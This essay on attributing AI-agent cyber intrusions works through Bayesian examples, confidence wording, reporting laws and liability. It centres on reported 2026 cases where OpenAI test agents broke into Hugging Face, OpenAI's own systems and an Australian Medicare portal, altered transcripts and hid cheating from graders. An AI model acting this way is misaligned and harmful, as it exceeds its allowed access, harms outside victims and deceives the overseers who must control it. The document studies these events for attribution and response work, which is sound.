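A source's interest in a claim makes the claim weaker evidence but doesn't refute it. Suppose 20% of suspected autonomous attacks really are autonomous, and a security vendor would announce an autonomous attack in 90% of the true cases and 30% of the false ones. After an announcement, the probability that the attack was autonomous is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If a more careful publisher also announced 90% of the true cases but only 5% of the false ones, the probability would be 82%. The vendor's announcement is much weaker evidence,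 but it still more than doubles the original probability, so the vendor's interest in selling security software is not enough reason to reject it.

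## How should the evidence be combined into a finding?

The arithmetic that shows how far to trust a vendor's announcement also works for logs, accounts and prompts. An investigator lists the possible explanations, asks how probable each piece of evidence would be under each one, and adjusts the odds. For an intrusion with signs of AI, three explanations matter most:

- AI-assisted: a person carried out the intrusion step by step and used AI tools for parts of it.
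- Directed: a person chose the target, and an AI agent did most of the work.
- Undirected: an AI agent attacked a target that no person chose or approved.

Investigators can easily leave out a possible explanation, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it did not mention that a developer might be testing its own agents.

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, gave CIA analysts a procedure for avoiding this mistake. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he observes that people are poor at thinking of every possibility, so he advises a group with different perspectives to list even remote ones before judging any. He would reject an explanation only if the evidence contradicts it, not because it lacks supporting evidence. By that rule, Hugging Face should have listed the possibility that no human was directing the AI, even though nothing in its logs pointed to it.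 Dhami (2019) describes the method as a guard against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for an answer one already favours.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another.

LR = P(observation if A is true) / P(observation if B is true)

Suppose half of AI agents would work through the night, but only 5% of human intruders would. Night activity is then 10 times as likely from an agent as from a human. Multiplying the old odds of an agent by this ratio gives the new odds, so if a human was 20 times as likely as an agent beforehand, a human is now only twice as likely.

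If an observation is equally probable under two explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't help choose between them, however dramatic it looks. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A manufacturer discovers that an intruder worked on its network for four days. Suppose that of every 1,000 intrusions with similar signs of AI, 700 are AI-assisted, 290 are directed and 10 are undirected. The next table gives the probability of each observation under each explanation, given the earlier ones.

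| Observation | AI-assisted | Directed | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity continues through all four nights | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| The intruder replaces dozens of failed steps within seconds | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Either: investigators recover a person's order to an agent to attack the manufacturer | 1% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Or: they search and find no such order | 99% | 70% | 99.9% |
| After finding no order: a developer finds the intrusion in the records of its own test agents, whose prompts do not mention the manufacturer | 0.01% | 0.1% | 30% |

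After the first observation, 35 of the 700 AI-assisted cases remain (5%), along with 145 directed and 5 undirected cases. Directed cases are therefore 145 of the remaining 185, or 78%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Stage | AI-assisted | Directed | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| After the night activity | 18.9% | 78.4% | 2.7% |
| After the quick replacements | 2.8% | 93.9% | 3.2% |
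| If investigators recover an order | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| If they find no order | 3.9% | 91.6% | 4.5% |
| If the developer's records then match | 0.03% | 6.3% | 93.6% |

Tempo and behaviour nearly eliminate the AI-assisted explanation, but they don't help distinguish a directed agent from an undirected one, because both work in much the same way. A directed attack was 29 times as likely as an undirected one before the two observations, and it still is after them. The probability of an undirected attack rises to 3.2% only because the AI-assisted explanation has become less likely. An undirected agent might be slightly more likely to run all night, since nobody is there to pause it, but raising that probability from 50% to 60% would only lower the odds from 29 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

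The recovered order makes the odds that the attack was directed 300 times higher. Failing to find an order lowers them only from 29:1 to about 20:1, because operators often delete their orders or keep them where investigators can't look. The developer's records shift the odds towards the undirected explanation by a factor of 300.

The match is so informative only because the developer can read the prompts. An account name alone would not show who chose the manufacturer. If the first prompt had named the manufacturer, the result would be much the same as recovering an order.

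Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that no routine can calculate attribution, and warn that mathematical abstraction can conceal a lack of insight. The warning is fair, because an investigator who reported a probability of 93.6% would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. The calculation is still useful for finding which evidence changes the result and which guesses the result depends on. Heuer's procedure has a similar purpose, and its optional numerical version requires the same figures as the first table.

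### Errors in combining evidence

An analyst who treats speed, volume and parallelism as three separate pieces of evidence counts the same fact three times, because hundreds of agents working in parallel produce many actions with short gaps between them. Suppose a human intruder is initially 20 times as likely as an agent, and each of the three features is ten times as probable with an agent. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000, which makes an agent 50 times as likely as a human. If the parallel sessions account for the speed and volume, the combined ratio stays close to 10, and a human is still about twice as likely.

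Putting the evidence in a table doesn't prevent double counting. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests a first ranking of explanations by how many pieces of evidence contradict them. If speed, volume and parallelism each get a row, they count three times against the human explanation. However, Heuer calls the count rough and leaves the final judgement to the analyst.

Ignoring base rates is as serious a mistake here as it is for software that guesses which model wrote a program. If one intrusion in 1,000 were undirected, rather than ten in 1,000, the same evidence from the developer would make an undirected attack 59% probable instead of 94%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it may differ between settings. A company that hosts AI test material, for example, is probably more exposed to runaway test agents than a manufacturer is.

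A related mistake is to confuse the probability of the evidence with the probability of the explanation. Bollinger and colleagues adapt a formula for the probability of a behaviour, given a system's hidden properties and its circumstances. They apply it to an authorised backup that runs at 03:00 and goes to an external server, and conclude that there is a "high threat probability". That conclusion requires the probability of the hidden properties given the behaviour, which the formula doesn't provide. If a company finds 51 such backups in a year, of which 50 come from badly set timers and one is malicious, the chance that any given one is malicious is about 2%.

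Investigators can also put too much trust in records that the agent could have altered. OpenAI's agents, for example, altered some of their transcripts. The worked example assumes a 0.1% chance that the developer's records would show no order if a person had given one. If that chance were 1%, because an agent or an employee could edit the files, the probability of an undirected attack would fall from 94% to 60%. A copy of the prompts on a system that neither the agent nor the operator could reach would justify the 0.1% figure.

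People also stage evidence, so Heuer suggests noting how easily someone could fake each item and who would want to. Rid and Buchanan describe working hours as easy to fake, and the AI agents that Balassone and colleagues tested copied techniques from known hacking groups. The easiest thing to fake is the absence of a human order, because an operator who wants the police to blame a runaway agent only has to delete a few messages. Heuer warns that a well-planned deception leaves little trace, so analysts should not rule one out until they have searched for it systematically.

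Some evidence seems to point to AI only because nobody has considered another explanation. Bollinger and colleagues treat effort out of proportion to the goal as one of the best signs of an autonomous AI. Twelve years earlier, Rid and Buchanan interpreted wasted resources and repeated attacks on the same target as possible signs of a large organisation with confused tasking. Both interpretations are reasonable, so excess effort is poor evidence for distinguishing an AI agent from a state agency.

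### Which evidence bears on which question

The ratings below are judgements about typical cases, and a particular case can differ.

| Evidence | Did an AI agent carry out the steps? | Did a person choose the target? | How easily could someone stage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and volume | Weak, since scripts are fast too | None | Easily, with a script |
| Activity through several nights | Moderate | None | Fairly easily, with shifts or a script |
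| Many quick and varied corrections | Strong | None | With difficulty |
| Style of the code or text | Weak, since a person can run a model's code | None | Easily, by copying it |
| Identity of the model | Weak | None, but it suggests who holds the prompts | Fairly easily, by imitating another model |
| Accounts, servers and payments | Weak | Weak, since they show who supplied the means | Fairly easily, with stolen accounts |
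| An order that names the target | Moderate | Strong, if a person wrote it | Fairly easily, for anyone who controls the files |
| No order found | None | Weak | Very easily, by deleting messages |
| Full session records at a provider or developer | Strong | Strong | Hard for outsiders, easier for the company or its agents |
| The operator's own statement | Weak | Weak | Very easily |

A victim usually has only the evidence in the first four rows, none of which bears on the choice of target. Heuer advises analysts to consider merging two explanations when little or no evidence separates them. A victim working from its own logs should therefore report that an AI agent probably carried out the attack, and leave open whether a person sent it.

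### Stating confidence

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. In their account, investigators ask how an intrusion happened, what kind of operation it was, and who was behind it and why. Uncertainty tends to grow in that order, because attack code rarely reveals a motive. To answer the last question, investigators need a wider range of sources. In the case of MOONLIGHT MAZE, a series of intrusions into American defence and research networks discovered in 1998, they combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, and attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

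Execution autonomy is largely a question of how an operation was carried out, while origin of intent is a question of who was behind it and why, so a finding should state a confidence level for each. Rid and Buchanan thought that only states had enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. This is less true of AI agents, because companies and operators hold the prompts. Two companies traced the Hugging Face intrusion by comparing records, although a government can force a company to hand over its records.

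American intelligence analysts state likelihood and confidence separately. In *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules set by ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and analysts must not state it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Under the rules, they should also name plausible alternatives and say what new information would change their minds.

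The usual confidence levels are low, moderate and high, but the rules don't define them. In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The university also pointed out that the same factors affect likelihood and confidence, which makes some combinations absurd, such as a low-confidence judgement that one country will almost certainly invade another.

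That criticism applies to the manufacturer's case before the developer finds a match. The calculation gives a 95% probability that a person chose the target, counting both AI-assisted and directed attacks. Most of that certainty comes from the guess that one intrusion in 100 is undirected. If the rate were one in ten, and directed attacks made up 20% instead of 29%, the result would be 60%. "Likely" is therefore a more honest word than "almost certain". An invented finding for this stage might read:

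> An AI agent very likely carried out most of the intrusion. Confidence in this judgement is moderate. The manufacturer's logs, which the intruder could not change, show activity through four nights and dozens of varied corrections made within seconds. A skilled team working in shifts could have left similar traces. A person likely chose the manufacturer as a target. Confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on an assumption about how most such attacks begin, and investigators have found no order to attack it. An agent may have chosen the target without being told to. The agent's first prompt, or a match in an AI developer's records, could reverse the judgement about the target.

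The reasons for a confidence rating matter more than the label, since readers can't otherwise tell what "moderate" or "low" means. For example, without Anthropic's reasons, outsiders couldn't judge its "high confidence" that a Chinese state group was behind the 2025 espionage case.

If the developer's records then match, the finding on execution becomes "almost certainly", with high confidence. The finding on intent reverses, and an agent likely chose the manufacturer without a person's order. "Likely" is again the cautious choice, because the calculated probability is 94% with the original guesses but only about 60% if undirected attacks are rarer or the records less reliable. Confidence in that judgement should stay moderate until someone outside the company checks the prompts.

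## Who has to respond when no human directed the attack?

If a person sent an AI agent to break into a manufacturer's network, the manufacturer needs the police. If the agent chose the manufacturer without an order, the police may have nobody to look for, and the manufacturer needs to reach the company or person running the agent, who may not know about the attack.

### What each finding requires

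| | A person chose the target | No person chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the attacks | Police, and providers that close the attacker's accounts | The developer or operator that is running the agent |
| What to search for | A suspect, accomplices, stolen data | Every run that used the same model, test or stolen keys |
| How other victims learn of it | Investigators share indicators of compromise | The operator searches its own records |
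| Penalty | Prison or sanctions | Fines or damages, mostly for carelessness |

The quickest measure against a human attacker is an account ban. It stops an agent that depends on a hosted model, but the attacker can open or steal another account, so only an arrest ends the threat for good. If the attacker is abroad, prosecutors can still file charges and governments can impose sanctions. International law also makes a state responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

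When no human directed the agent, its operator has to end the run and revoke every password and key the agent collected, because these may still work after the run ends. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July 2026 and read 956 stored secrets. On the same day, in a separate test, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Stopping the first test would not have removed that key.

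The operator also needs to decide in advance what counts as an incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends setting thresholds for scanning, unauthorised access and use of credentials, and isolating the agent before anyone restores its access. By that standard, OpenAI would have stopped its test on 27 June, when staff saw agents scanning the internal network. That was almost two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

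Finding the victims can be the largest part of the response. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records and had notified over 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An individual running one agent would have far fewer records to search, but may not have kept them.

The operator should preserve more than logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, reconstruct the test environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A developer that deletes the model version or hastily rebuilds the environment makes such an investigation impossible. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months and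 suggests starting with narrower ones that could establish the basic facts sooner.

If the operator is anonymous or has abandoned the agent, the model provider can cut it off. If the operator was running their own copy of the model, the company renting out the server may be the only one that can.

### What the reporting laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives them 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

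- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

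The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest to applying, since the agents tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded the test, but OpenAI could argue that the deception did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the case and that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, calls the law's narrowing a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one.

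The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This is a test of execution autonomy, so a criminal's agent that works unattended for a week could meet it even though the criminal named the victim. Developers need to know how closely someone was watching, which the measures of autonomy describe inconsistently.

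A report under SB 53 may never reach the victim. According to the copy of the reporting section published by CounselStack, a legal research site, the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies may receive reports. Reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information.

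New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is stricter but will not take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version, signed in March, adopted some of California's key definitions. If New York reads "critical safety incident" as California does, the shorter deadline will not cover cases like Hugging Face. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, says only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a victim can't sue under it over a late report.

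In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Because the Act excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, it is doubtful that it covers an unreleased model under test.

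All these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, believes it has happened or learns that its model was involved. A developer that doesn't search its records can therefore remain unaware of an incident for months without missing a deadline.

OpenAI has proposed changing the Californian law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's call for developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This monitoring would cover the right events and make early discovery more likely, but the passage Engadget quotes doesn't mention telling the affected organisation.

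### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending in Australia for a test. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. OpenAI told the agency by email that the model had read program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file, and that OpenAI's own review had found no access to patient records. The task included looking up Medicare statistics, but no person had asked the agent to break into the portal.

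Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026, eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks in (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public |
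| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia could have looked at its own logs in the meantime.

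None of the three reporting regimes would have helped Services Australia, even if each deadline had started on 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline | Why it would not have worked | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 27 August | Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | Not yet in force | New York's Department of Financial Services |
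| EU code of practice | 17 August | Probably not serious enough, and the victim was outside the EU | The EU's AI Office |

Australian law didn't clearly require OpenAI to report the breach, although it was the only party that knew. The country's data-breach scheme protects personal information and puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds it, which here was the victim. A ministerial briefing on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

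OpenAI's choice of mailbox also caused delay. The mailbox was meant for people who have spotted a weakness in a government system, and OpenAI's email concerned a "security vulnerability", although its own model had already used the weakness to get in. Staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours and at first rated the incident "low" in impact. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says that people at OpenAI saw the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts. Calling the Australian Signals Directorate at the same time would probably have saved several days.

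The government made mistakes too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His office heard of the breach nine days after the email. A rule that only sets a deadline for the developer would not address that second delay.

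OpenAI told the hearing that it will now notify organisations before it fully understands an incident, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours. Anthropic said that it would report within days, and that it had found no Australian cases after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. Both companies supported mandatory reporting.

On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". However, the recommendations only call for officials to consider time limits for reporting and do not yet create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

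### Crimes that need intent

Computer-crime laws are written for intentional break-ins. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Australia's Criminal Code requires that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent is not a person who can be charged, and the employees who started its test did not intend a break-in they knew nothing about. The argument changes if staff learn that their agents are attacking outsiders and let them continue. OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents were reaching the internet, but that does not mean they knew the agents were inside another company.

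Australian ministers set up a taskforce to consider whether the Medicare breach was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, compiled from press reports with the help of AI, reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also asserts that the agent broke no current law, but the police's explanation does not establish that, and Albanese did not directly respond when a journalist asked him about it.

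The Australian review suggests an offence that would not require prosecutors to show that anyone wanted the attack. A company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct would be guilty if it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would need evidence about tests, warnings and safeguards, and the developer would hold most of it.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil lawsuit who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else's negligence. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not argue in its defence that its agents had picked the target. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and the court would then look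 at the warnings in May and June. In the opinion of Jake Williams, a security specialist on IANS's faculty, the lack of extra monitoring after those warnings is "nothing short of negligence", but a court would also hear OpenAI's side.

AB 316 doesn't apply to criminal cases, so a prosecutor still has to prove intent, and an operator who didn't order an attack can say so in their defense.

### Regulators, senators and the US–China channel

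Regulators can act without a suspect. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can pursue an unfair business practice without proving that the company intended harm. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A senator can demand documents and testimony but can't bring charges.

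The states responded first. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. The preservation requests may be the most useful step, because they protect the evidence whichever explanation is right.

The worst mistake between governments would be to treat a company's runaway agent as a state's attack. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. One government could use the channel to tell the other that an intrusion came from a test. The other would have little reason to believe this without the prompts, which the company holds and may not want to send to a foreign government.

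### When the finding is wrong

Some security specialists think responders spend too much effort on who or what was behind an attack. Hugging Face's response supports this view as far as containment goes. Before anyone knew whose agents had broken in, the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, just as it would have done after a human break-in. Werner would hold the people who deployed an AI responsible whether or not it acted on its own. AB 316 applies much the same principle to lawsuits.

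Both points are sound, but neither removes the need to find out who, if anyone, directed the attack. Containment protects one victim, and an agent that loses access there can attack another. Werner's principle also requires identifying the responsible party. If a criminal ran the agent through a stolen account, the principle would hold the wrong party responsible until someone traced the operator.

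When no human directed an attack, police may look for a person who does not exist. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. Detectives who followed the traffic to the cloud company Modal might have suspected the customer whose program the agents had taken over. Meanwhile, the test ended only after the agents had attacked OpenAI as well. If they had moved on to a hospital instead, a criminal investigation that began with warrants and interviews would have been too slow.

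The opposite mistake leaves a criminal group free. If investigators wrongly conclude that a developer's agent acted on its own, the developer ends the run and changes its keys, and the police close the case. A group that had directed the agent through a hijacked account keeps the stolen data and can start again elsewhere, while hosting companies delete the connection records that could have identified it. An agent trying to pass a test is unlikely to sell customer files, so a company that blames such an agent may not warn its customers about fraud or prepare for a ransom demand.

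Responders can often guard against both mistakes at once. Suppose that asking the large AI developers to search their records takes the manufacturer one day's work, and that an undirected agent, if nobody asks, would do damage equal to 50 days' work. Asking is worthwhile if the probability of an undirected agent is above one in 50, or 2%. In the worked example it was 4.5% after investigators had searched for an order and found none, so the manufacturer should contact the developers even though a person was far more likely to be behind the attack. The developers have no general duty to answer a private company, so there is good reason for the police to ask them too.
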